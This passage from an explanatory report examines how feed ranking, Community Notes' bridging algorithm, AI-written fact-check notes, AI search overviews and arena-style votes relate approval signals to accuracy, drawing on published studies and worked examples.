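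This complicates the Facebook result, because ranking can still affect a chronological feed if it helped determine whom the user follows. Some of the untrustworthy posts in Facebook's chronological feeds could have come from accounts that users first found through the ranked feed, though nobody has measured how many.

### Experiments with re-ranked feeds

Other researchers have designed their own rankings, but most have measured polarization instead of accuracy. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X. Showing people fewer of these posts for ten days improved their feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000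 users of Bluesky, a smaller network, during the 2024 election campaign. A more diverse feed reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable.

The largest of these experiments, which ran for six months around the 2024 US election, did test participants' knowledge. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some of the rankings raised posts that were constructive or likely to appeal to both parties, an approach called bridging-based ranking. Another, "Add News", inserted posts from 95 credible news sources on topics that interested the user, up to 15% of the feed.

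Across all five rankings, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. None of the rankings had a significant effect on news knowledge, including Add News, which was meant to increase it. People with Add News also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.

The extension may have had too little exposure to make a difference, because it worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media mainly on their phones. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* reports better results from a trial with 3,395 Instagram or WhatsApp users in France and Germany. The researchers asked one group to follow two reliable news accounts for two weeks and the other to follow accounts that didn't cover news. The first group ended with more knowledge and more accurate beliefs. This suggests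 that changing what people see in a feed can make them better informed, although the trial didn't test ranking.

Effects are also small because most people see little misinformation. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* describes political misinformation as a tiny part of social media. A ranking that removed all of it would barely change the average user's knowledge, even if it helped the few people who see a lot of it. An experiment that reports only averages could miss that benefit.

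Stray and colleagues also found that better rankings do not always reduce engagement. Their alternatives reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. A platform's existing feed therefore does not always maximize engagement, and it may be possible to improve it for society without hurting the company. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) applies this idea to misinformation by reordering a platform's ranked list to raise the expected credibility of what the user sees while keeping engagement about the same. The method could run in a browser extension without the platform's cooperation, but it still needs a field test of its effect on what users believe.

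All these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. If a platform changed the ranking for everybody, people would also share different posts and writers would produce different ones. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulated such a change with data from Italian political debate on Twitter. In their model, a chronological feed for all users lowered engagement, spread attention over more accounts and made separate audiences overlap more. The simulation did not include the accuracy of posts. The researchers checked it against real retweets but not against a real change of ranking.

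### From choosing posts to writing answers

A feed can only rank posts that people have already written. If the only two posts about WD-40 are the hospital's dull one and the user's funny one, the platform has to put one first. A language model can write a third that is sympathetic, easy to read and correct. It can also write a false one that is more persuasive than anything in the feed. Training on approval can therefore improve an answer more than ranking can improve a feed, but it can also do more damage.

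Feeds influence what people write, but slowly. Peretti could see which BuzzFeed posts did well under Facebook's new weights, and any publisher in his position has a reason to produce more like them. Training a model on predicted approval, as in RLHF, has a similar effect without waiting for writers to notice what does well. Researchers have also trained models to write posts for simulated social media audiences.

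Ranking AI-generated answers involves almost the same weighting problem. A company that combines thumbs-up ratings, return visits and conversation length into one score has to decide how much weight to give each, and its choice can reverse the order of two answers, just as it can with two posts. YouTube's experience with satisfaction surveys also applies. Asking people whether they were satisfied corrects for misleading titles and wasted time, but someone who knows the subject has to check accuracy separately.

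An AI answer is harder to check for accuracy than a social media post. YouTube's evaluators consider the speaker's reputation, and posts in the feed experiments were mostly judged by their source. A newly written answer has no such record, so someone has to check its claims one by one. A false post in a public feed may also attract corrections that other readers can see, whereas usually only one person reads a chatbot's answer.

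Anger may matter less in a private chat, where there is no opposing side to provoke and no audience to share the outrage with. The audit's result on stated preferences is more likely to apply to chatbots. When participants chose the tweets they wanted, they removed criticism of their own side and kept criticism of the other. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers can likewise reward the ones that agree with them.

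## Community Notes: ratings that count when opposing users agree

Bridging-based ranking looks for approval from people who usually disagree, to stop people from simply rewarding what they already believe. X uses a form of it for Community Notes, short notes that volunteers write to correct misleading posts or add context. X displays a note under the post if enough other contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

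The programme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Ordinary voting did not work well. Poynter (2021) reported that in the first weeks, most users who assessed a tweet claiming the 2020 US presidential election was rigged said it was not misleading and rated notes supporting debunked claims as helpful.

### How the algorithm scores a note

An early version of Birdwatch selected notes if at least 84% of their ratings were "helpful". Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm that replaced it. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and the algorithm predicts each rating with the formula

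rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The baseline reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful in general. Leniency adjusts for raters who approve of nearly everything or almost nothing. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The algorithm uses matrix factorization to estimate these viewpoints based on which raters tend to approve of the same notes, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing.

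Only the note's helpfulness decides whether X shows it. In the 2022 version, the whole procedure had four steps:

1. Remove raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five.
2. Estimate all the terms in the formula and give each note a provisional label. A note is "helpful" at 0.40 or above and "not helpful" at −0.08 or below. Anything in between "needs more ratings".
3. Remove raters whose early ratings matched these labels less than 66% of the time, along with people whose own notes had done badly. This removed about half of the raters.
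4. Estimate everything again and apply the same thresholds.

The third step filters out careless raters, but it could also remove an expert who correctly rejects notes that others like.

X has since added further rules, including a check based on the reasons raters give, which is described in Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to the official documentation. If more raters than expected mark a note "incorrect", given how they usually respond, the note has to reach a higher threshold, and a strong enough signal blocks it. This is the closest the algorithm comes to checking accuracy, though it still depends on raters noticing the error.

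### Two notes with the same share of votes

Suppose a politician posts that crime has doubled in her city. Note A calls her a liar and links to a rival party's blog. Note B gives the official figures. The table shows invented votes from left-leaning and right-leaning raters.

| | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | All raters who approve | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
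| Note A | 175 of 175 | 5 of 25 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 0.20 |
| Note B | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0.50 |

To work out the last column, let the baseline be 0.4, let all raters be equally lenient, and give left-leaning raters a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. Note A's average rating is 1.0 on the left and 0.2 on the right, so

0.4 + helpfulness − note's viewpoint = 1.0

0.4 + helpfulness + note's viewpoint = 0.2.

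Adding the two equations gives 0.8 + 2 × helpfulness = 1.2, so Note A's helpfulness is 0.20 and its viewpoint is −0.40. The same calculation gives Note B a helpfulness of 0.50 and a viewpoint of −0.10. Only Note B passes the 0.40 helpfulness threshold, although Note A has ten times as many favourable votes. The old 84% rule would have selected both.

If no right-leaning people had rated Note A, the algorithm could have attributed its unanimous approval to helpfulness, viewpoint or a mix of both. Wojcik and colleagues therefore added a penalty for large values, five times as strong for helpfulness as for viewpoint. With this penalty, the algorithm would attribute most of the approval to viewpoint and give Note A a helpfulness of about 0.10. More votes from the left would hardly change this.

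### Are the displayed notes accurate?

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users who were not Birdwatch contributors. Some saw only a potentially misleading tweet, while others also saw a note. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. The new algorithm's notes also seemed more helpful to both Democrats (by about 3 percentage points) and Republicans (by about 10).

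In a second survey in April 2022, the reduction was only about 26%. The researchers had used the December results to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. The second survey also included notes with scores somewhat below the display threshold. In separate A/B tests, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

These results show that notes change minds. But the surveys counted any drop in agreement with the tweet as better understanding, so a persuasive false note on a true tweet would also have counted as a success.

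In the surveys, notes reduced agreement with a tweet's claim but had no significant effect on how accurate people said the tweet was. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept that a claim is wrong but still call the tweet "accurate" because they think it reflects some larger truth. A company that asks users whether an answer is accurate could run into the same problem.

In a 2024 study, Allen and colleagues examined notes on COVID-19 and vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). This is the best evidence that the system selects accurate notes, but it covers a subject with plenty of authoritative sources.

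*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a less favourable result. It used a language model to check health notes in stages. Among notes that raters had found helpful, 11.7% failed the relevance check and 14.0% failed the correctness check. The researchers examined 89 of the notes marked relevant but incorrect, and concluded that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour. However, the language model can also be wrong, so 14.0% is not a firm error rate.

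### Coverage, delay and coordinated rating

Only 10.9% of proposed notes are visible on X, according to Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*. Disagreement between the two sides is part of the reason, but many notes also have too few ratings. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that a note effectively needs ten ratings to be displayed, and that 54% of the notes still undecided have fewer.

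*Fact-check?* (2026) compares the notes with the verdicts of Grok, X's built-in chatbot, on 19,042 posts that users had asked it to check. Contributors wrote critical notes on 25.4% of the posts Grok judged false. X displayed a critical note on 27.5% of the posts that had one, or about 7% of all the posts judged false. It did so on 1.6% of the posts judged true, and more than a third of the notes displayed on those posts concerned framing, context or side details without disputing the main claim. If Grok was mostly right, the system picks out false posts reasonably well but leaves about 93% of them uncorrected.

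The notes that do appear may come too late. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note. If a false post has already received 80% of the reposts it would get without a note, a note with that effect would prevent 46% of the remaining 20%, or about 9% of the total. According to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), criticism of these delays led X to announce a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025.

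Requiring agreement also makes it easier to block a note. In the earlier example, if three of the eight right-leaning raters who approved Note B changed their votes, its helpfulness would fall from 0.50 to 0.35 and X would stop showing it.

Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes an apparent case of coordinated rating. An account called Shadow of Ezra posted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine, and a note refuting it reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note "not helpful", and after about a day the note lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused this, but reporters found at least 20 other times when Shadow of Ezra or a second channel urged subscribers to rate notes.

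Part of the weakness is that the algorithm treats new raters as politically neutral until it has enough of their ratings, as Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. After accounting for viewpoint, the algorithm also gives every rater equal influence on a note's helpfulness. A partisan with few past ratings can therefore appear impartial.

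The proposed method multiplies the note's helpfulness in the formula by a number for each rater, which is higher for people whose ratings follow note quality more closely. In tests on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the existing algorithm's accuracy on heavily rated notes. It was also more resistant to simulated attacks. The researchers had no independent record of which notes were good, so they measured accuracy as closeness to the estimate based on all the ratings. The tests therefore don't show whether that estimate was right.

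### Agreement is not the same as truth

People who disagree about politics can still share a false belief. The idea that WD-40 helps arthritis isn't tied to a political party, so people on both sides could approve a note endorsing it. Adjusting for political viewpoint also wouldn't correct the lean towards "yes" that White found in health searches. Conversely, a true note can fail because one side refuses to accept it.

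Supporters can reply that bridging removes one important reason for approving a false note, namely that it helps the rater's own side. When people on both sides approve of a note, party loyalty is a poor explanation, so the note's evidence becomes a more likely one. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research that offers some support, showing that politically balanced groups of ordinary people can identify misinformation about as accurately as professional fact-checkers. That result may not fully apply to Community Notes, where raters choose which notes to rate.

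Raters also seem to respond to sources. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found links to professional fact-checkers in at least 7% of English notes rated helpful but only 1% of those rated not helpful. Notes with such links generally scored higher, though raters were also more likely to say that the notes' sources were missing or unreliable.

Birdwatch's stated goal was more modest than its supporters sometimes claim. According to a note quoted by Poynter (2022), it was meant to add helpful context, not "to adjudicate facts". Bridging helps accuracy mainly when partisanship misleads people, and on other subjects it may work little better than a vote.

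### Training AI on the ratings

Language models could help relieve a shortage of notes. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that both people and AI systems write notes while human raters continue to decide which ones appear. Developers would then use the ratings to train the AI writers, a method the researchers call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF).

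Reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but the approval has to come from a diverse community. An insulting note that pleases only one party would therefore earn a low reward. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training a model on scientists' citations, a method that does not involve opposing groups.

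X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. The largest, called the Community Writer, uses a version of Grok that developers trained on what people had previously found helpful. Miller and colleagues describe how it works:

- One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note.
- Grok researches the post on the web and on X, and drafts up to three notes. A second model picks the one that raters seem most likely to approve, much as in best-of-n sampling.
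- Other models reject drafts that are unlikely to succeed. One of them also compares screenshots of the post and the cited sources to check that the images match.
- After X publishes the draft for rating, another model watches the votes and deletes the note if it is doing badly, sometimes after only three or four ratings.

X's quotas promote the same goal. An AI writer's hit rate is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes that count towards the quota. A writer with 15 helpful notes and five unhelpful ones out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and can write 50 new notes a day. At 20%, the limit rises to 500.

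In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI. These are the company's own figures. They combine the effects of training, filtering and deletion, so they do not show how much RLCF contributed. They also measure approval, views and speed, with no separate check of whether the notes were true.

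### An independent test of AI-written notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok for research and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for writing, neither of which they trained on ratings for this purpose. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters who chose "helpful" or "somewhat helpful" could tag a note with reasons for approval, and those who chose "not helpful" or "somewhat helpful" could tag it with reasons for criticism. The tag figures below come from posts with both AI and human notes.

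| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Reached "helpful" status | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Reached "not helpful" status | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| "Good sources", as a reason for approval | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| "Note not needed", as a reason for criticism | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| "Incorrect", as a reason for criticism | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Fewer AI notes appeared, but the comparison was unfair because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it. Their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 versus 0.18).

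The preference for AI notes also varied with raters' politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Under bridging, approval from neutral and left-leaning raters alone would not be enough for these notes to pass the threshold.

Raters evidently liked the AI notes for their sources and neutral tone. The small difference on correctness in the table could easily be due to chance. The websites cited in AI notes were somewhat more reliable on average, scoring 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting, compared with 3.21 for those in human notes. But a note can misreport a reliable source, and the reliability ratings covered only 58% of the AI notes' links and 38% of the human ones. Li and Bakker did not have experts check the notes' claims, so the study shows that people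 found AI notes more helpful but doesn't establish that the notes were more accurate.

*GitSearch* (2026), an offline study of AI-written notes, scored facts separately from helpfulness. But its scoring instructions were to check whether the facts in an AI note were consistent with those in a human note that raters had found helpful. An AI note could therefore score well by repeating the human writer's mistake and lose points for correcting it.

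X began collecting more detailed feedback in February 2026 with Collaborative Notes. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), Grok drafts a note, then revises it in response to ratings and written suggestions. A contributor can now point out that a date is wrong, a detail that a "not helpful" rating alone could not convey.

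## AI search answers: fewer clicks, and votes that reward citations

Unlike contributors to Community Notes, people who use AI search rarely explain what is wrong with an answer. When a search engine showed only links, it could at least record which page people chose. Many of those clicks disappear when an answer appears above the links, so the company has to rely more on ratings of the whole answer.

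### How many clicks disappear

In March 2025, the Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that people clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

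These searches differed in other ways too. Google showed overviews more often for long queries and for questions. Someone who types "facebook" wants a website, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg may need only a number. After the researchers controlled for the wording of the query and each person's habits, the odds of a click were still about half as high when there was an overview. They could not rule out every other difference, so they make no claim about cause. They also collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so they may have misjudged which searches had shown an overview. Google said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

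An experiment in early 2026 gives stronger evidence. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, by Agarwal and Sen, reports that overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by about 39.8%. According to *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026), an opinion article critical of Google, the researchers paid 1,065 US adults to install a browser extension on their desktops for two weeks. The extension removed AI Overviews for one randomly chosen group, left Google unchanged for another, and sent everyone else to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. The table covers searches for which Google produced an overview.

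| | Overview removed | Overview shown |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to websites per search | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Searches with no click to a website | 54% | 73% |

More than 95% of the people whose overviews disappeared did not notice, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Overviews Cut Clicks Without Satisfaction Gain*, which reported on an early draft. Overviews reduced clicks only when they appeared at the top of the page, where Google put 85% of them.

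People with and without the overviews gave nearly identical ratings, on a five-point scale, for satisfaction, information quality and ease of finding information. These ratings measure how people felt about searching, so the overviews could have left them better or worse informed without changing the scores. The AI Mode group clicked even less and was less satisfied, but that comparison is less reliable because many of its members dropped out or found ways around the extension.

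Clicks also fell across US Google searches as a whole. The share that led to any click dropped from 41% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Sends 23% Of Queries To The Open Web*. The two figures come from different panels of users, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

### What a missing click can mean

A user who does not click may have found the right answer in the overview, believed a wrong one, or given up. All three look the same in a click log. A user who then rephrases the question was probably not satisfied, but someone who believes a false answer has no reason to search again.

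Google's head of search, Liz Reid, says that AI Overviews mostly remove "bounce clicks", in which a user visits a page, picks up one fact and leaves. If so, the logs would be missing little of value. But Google has published no data to support this, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt it. If overviews had mainly removed short visits, the remaining visits should have been longer on average. Radsch reports that people who reached a website stayed just as long, and left straight away just as often, whether or not they had seen an overview. By this measure, there are fewer clicks, but those that remain are about as informative as before.

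Clicks on the cited sources are especially scarce. They made up about 7% of clicks to websites on searches with an overview, or about 0.07 × 0.37 × 1,000 = 26 clicks per 1,000 searches. If an overview cites five pages, each gets about five of those clicks on average. That may be enough to compare sources for a very popular question, but not for an unusual one.

Overviews also make the corrections for position described earlier less reliable. Suppose a page at rank 1 gets 300 clicks from 1,000 searches without an overview and 180 with one. A developer who assumes that everyone still sees the page will conclude that it has become 40% less attractive, although the page hasn't changed. Measuring attention again would account for people who no longer look below the overview, but not for those who see the page and decide that they don't need it.

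Losing clicks does not always hurt accuracy. White's health studies showed that people favour pages that confirm their beliefs, so a search engine that has fewer clicks to learn from picks up less of that bias. But it also has less evidence about which pages are on topic, and the ratings that replace clicks have their own biases.

### The credit problem

Suppose someone asks an AI search engine whether WD-40 helps arthritis. The system runs several searches, picks five pages and writes, "Many people find that WD-40 eases stiff joints, though doctors do not recommend it." The user presses thumbs-down. There are several possible explanations:

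- The system searched only for ways to apply WD-40 to a joint, and never for whether it works.
- It ran the right searches but missed the hospital's page.
- One of its five sources was the forum post.
- All five sources were accurate, but the model turned "a few people claim" into "many people find".
- The user wanted a plain "yes".

A click on a list of links at least identifies one page, whereas a thumbs-down applies to the searches, the five sources and the writing together. If the company lowers the ranking of every source, four good pages drop because of the forum post's mistake. If it trains the language model to avoid such answers, it may penalise accurate summaries of the sources the model was given.

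With enough ratings, the company could look for patterns. If 20% of answers that use the forum post get a thumbs-down, compared with 5% of answers that don't use it but address similar questions, the post is a likely cause of the bad ratings. But if the system always retrieves the post with the same four pages, the company can't tell from the ratings which of the five is the problem. Hager and colleagues found a similar problem with clicks on a page that always appears at the same rank.

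More specific feedback would make this easier. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* cites a 2023 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which feedback on particular parts of a system worked better than feedback on the overall output, and combining several kinds of feedback worked best.

### NExT-Search and its simulated users

Dai and colleagues proposed NExT-Search in 2025 as a way to collect feedback on each stage of an AI search. In its User Debug Mode, people can inspect the system's work and correct it. Their example is a researcher planning a trip to SIGIR 2025, a conference on information retrieval:

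1. Searches. The user deletes a search for tourist attractions, adds one for the registration fee, and moves the search for the conference dates ahead of the one for flights.
2. Sources. The user removes an outdated page from 2023, puts the organisers' announcement above a news article, and limits the results to the conference's official website.
3. Answer. The draft gives the wrong dates and venue. The user flags the mistake and asks for cheaper hotels.

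After each correction, the system reruns the later stages and keeps the versions from before and after as training data. If many users add a search for the registration fee, for example, developers can train the system to include that search from the start.

Few people would do this much work for an ordinary search. NExT-Search therefore has a second setting, Shadow User Mode, in which a language model imitates the user. It builds a profile from the user's past searches, clicks and browsing, then suggests corrections the user would probably make. At first the user only has to approve them, and can leave more of the decisions to the model as its imitation improves. Dai and colleagues also suggest a "feedback store" where people could sell their corrected searches to others with similar problems.

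Dai and colleagues describe NExT-Search as a vision and illustrate it with invented examples, but report no test of either mode. They acknowledge that imitating a user well from limited data and protecting the privacy of the profiles are open problems.

Even if both modes worked as planned, their effect on accuracy would depend on the question. In the conference example, the user can check the dates on an official website. Someone with sore knees may have no way to check the answer, and could delete the hospital's page and keep the forum post. The system would then wrongly learn to prefer the forum post. A simulated user could repeat that mistake many times without the real user noticing, which would add feedback but no new evidence about whether WD-40 works.

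### Relevant to a person, useful to a model

Even accurate ratings of each source might not identify the pages that a language model needs. In ordinary search, the same person reads and judges the pages. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in AI search, the model processes the pages and the person judges only the answer. A ranking that learns from people's clicks, as Google's FastSearch partly does, may therefore favour pages that are easy for people to use but less helpful to the model.

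Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured this difference. They defined the usefulness of a passage to a model as

usefulness = accuracy with the passage − accuracy without it.

Researchers asked four language models factual questions, first without any passages and then with one passage at a time. A passage counted as useful if the model's answer was wrong without it and right with it. On two of the three sets of questions, only about half of the passages that people had marked as good evidence were useful to a given model.

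Part of this gap follows from how "useful" is defined. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, answered 34.5% of the questions from Google users correctly without help, so no passage could count as useful for those questions. Accuracy is easier to interpret. This table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly with different evidence.

| Evidence given to the model | Google users' questions | Trivia questions | Bing users' questions |
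|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 71.3 | 20.8 |
| Top 20 search results | 64.1 | 90.4 | 47.6 |
| Top 20 results and the passages people chose | 67.4 | 91.6 | 49.3 |
| Only the passages people chose | 73.6 | 91.4 | 70.7 |
| Only the passages useful to the model | 82.2 | 97.2 | 75.5 |

The model did best with the passages that were useful to it, but the researchers selected those passages using the correct answers, which a search engine doesn't have. The last row is therefore an upper limit that a search engine is unlikely to reach.

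The third and fourth rows are more practical. On the Bing questions, the passages people chose raised accuracy to 70.7% when the model received nothing else, but to only 49.3% when it also received the top 20 search results. The extra passages evidently interfered. A poor link that a person could ignore on a results page can spoil an AI answer, so leaving out bad sources may matter as much as finding good ones.

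Some passages also seem to be harder for a model to use. Among the passages people had chosen, the useful ones tended to have lower perplexity, meaning their text was more predictable to the model. This fits the idea that a model benefits more from text it can process easily, but doesn't prove it.

Human judgement still has an advantage because it works reasonably well for every model. Each model did worse with passages selected for a different model than with those chosen by people. The models were also poor at identifying which passages would help them. When choosing from 20 search results, their best overall scores were between 50 and 54 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both wrong choices and missed passages.

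Usefulness to a model is a closer measure of accuracy than clicks are, because it depends on whether the final answer is right. But measuring usefulness this way requires knowing the right answer. When the answer isn't known, companies may instead ask users which response they prefer.

### What voters reward in Search Arena

Search Arena uses the same anonymous voting as Chatbot Arena, but for AI systems that search the web. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025. The conversations came from 11,650 users in 136 countries and involved 13 models. Only about a fifth of the requests were for a simple fact, and the rest were for things like recommendations, explanations and analysis.

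To find out what voters preferred, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI system a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Two equally strong systems each have a 50% chance of winning. The researchers then accounted for differences between the answers, such as length. Each difference has a coefficient, which is positive if voters tended to prefer answers with more of that feature. The last column of the table uses the coefficient to show how often, leaving out ties, an answer would beat one from an equally strong system if it had one unit more of that feature on the study's standardised scale.

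| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | +0.334 | 58% |
| More citations | +0.209 | 55% |
| More citations that support their claims | +0.285 | 57% |
| More citations that are irrelevant to their claims | +0.273 | 57% |
| Wikipedia among the sources | −0.071 | 48% |

Voters favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an advantage as supporting ones. Some irrelevant citations led to pages on a loosely related subject, and others to pages that said something slightly different from the answer. A reader would have to open the page to notice either problem, and judging by the Pew data, people seldom do. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect on votes.

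The findings on supporting and irrelevant citations come from a smaller analysis of about 800 conversations. A language model split each answer into claims and compared every claim with the cited page, so some citations may be mislabeled. All the results are correlations. A system that cites more pages may have searched more thoroughly, and voters could be rewarding the better answer that resulted. One Perplexity system won 63.9% of its contests when it retrieved a large amount of web text and 57.6% when it retrieved a medium amount. More thorough searching could explain part of the preference for citations, but it explains the preference for irrelevant ones less convincingly.

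The result for Wikipedia is small and does not show that voters dislike accurate sources. Miroyan and colleagues examined losing answers that cited Wikipedia and found that the articles were often out of date, or too long and general for the question. In one case, the user asked for sports news, and the winning answer cited a news outlet with more recent information. Voters slightly favoured answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, but the researchers don't say whether those sources were right.

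The votes do contain some information about quality. On a sample of 100 conversations, three experts agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, leaving out ties, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. The researchers also compared the same Gemini model with and without web search, hiding the citations so that these could not affect the vote. Voters preferred the version with search on factual questions, but had no clear preference across all requests.

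### When people checked the citations

In an earlier study, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines in February and March 2023. They hired 34 people to rate the answers and check them against the cited pages. These assessors rated how helpful and informative an answer seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5, before they checked its citations, so they judged helpfulness from the same position as an ordinary reader.

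The researchers used two measures for citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. Citation recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their citations. If an answer has ten sentences and only one citation, which fully supports its sentence, its precision is 100% but its recall is 10%.

| Search engine | Perceived usefulness | Citation precision | Citation recall |
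|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Bing Chat had the most reliable citations but seemed the least useful. YouChat seemed the most useful, even though only about one in nine of its sentences were fully supported by its citations. Across the four search engines, usefulness and citation precision had a correlation of −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

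Liu and colleagues think the explanation is copying. A sentence copied from a web page will almost always match that page, but it may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from its sources. Its citations were correct, but its answer was largely irrelevant. A system that departs further from its sources can give a more relevant answer, but is more likely to say things they do not support. The researchers found that search engines whose wording was closer to the cited pages had higher precision, which is consistent with this explanation.

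The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it is based on only four systems whose usefulness scores differ by less than 0.3 points. It also doesn't mean that accurate citations make an answer less useful. A good writer can answer the question in new words and still cite the right pages, and newer systems may do this better than those of early 2023. The study is better evidence that people can find an answer helpful without noticing that its citations are poor.

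An answer can have perfect citation precision and still be false, as when it says WD-40 relieves arthritis and links to the forum post. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that good citations let readers check a claim, though readers may not bother.

### Adjusting votes for length and style

A leaderboard ranks AI systems by the votes they receive, so a system could rise just by writing longer answers. The Bradley–Terry model that Miroyan and colleagues used to study voters can also correct for this. With a coefficient for length, it can estimate how strong each system would look if both answers were equally long.

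Suppose system A wins 60% of its votes against system B. Without adjustment, the difference in their strengths is the natural logarithm of 0.60 ÷ 0.40, which is 0.405. Now suppose A's answers are longer by one unit on the standardised scale, and length has the coefficient of 0.334 found in Search Arena. The adjusted difference is 0.405 − 0.334 = 0.071. If the answers were equally long, A's expected win rate would be only about 52%, so most of its lead came from length.

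The same calculation can include the number of citations, headings or lists. It works best when each system's answers vary in style. If A always wrote long answers and B always wrote short ones, no one could tell from their contests alone whether voters preferred A for its length or its content.

Adjusting for length can also remove deserved credit, since a longer answer may be better because it includes a warning or an exception. Voters in Search Arena seem to have partly accounted for this, since length had a much smaller effect on factual questions (0.156) than on requests in general. A leaderboard that uses one coefficient for all requests would correct too much for some and too little for others.

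The larger limitation is that developers can adjust only for features they have measured. Counting citations does not show whether they support the claims, and an answer of any length can have a confident or flattering tone. Suppose two answers about WD-40 each have 100 words and three citations. One correctly says it does not treat arthritis, and the other falsely says it does. If voters prefer the false answer, adjusting for length and citations will not reduce its lead, because the two answers are the same on both measures.

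Miroyan and colleagues suggest combining votes with separate measures of factual accuracy and of whether citations support the claims they accompany. Style adjustment changes the leaderboard but leaves the underlying votes as they were. A company that trains a model on raw votes, or on side-by-side comparisons like those used for ChatGPT, can still teach the model to write longer answers with more citations unless the company also corrects the training data.

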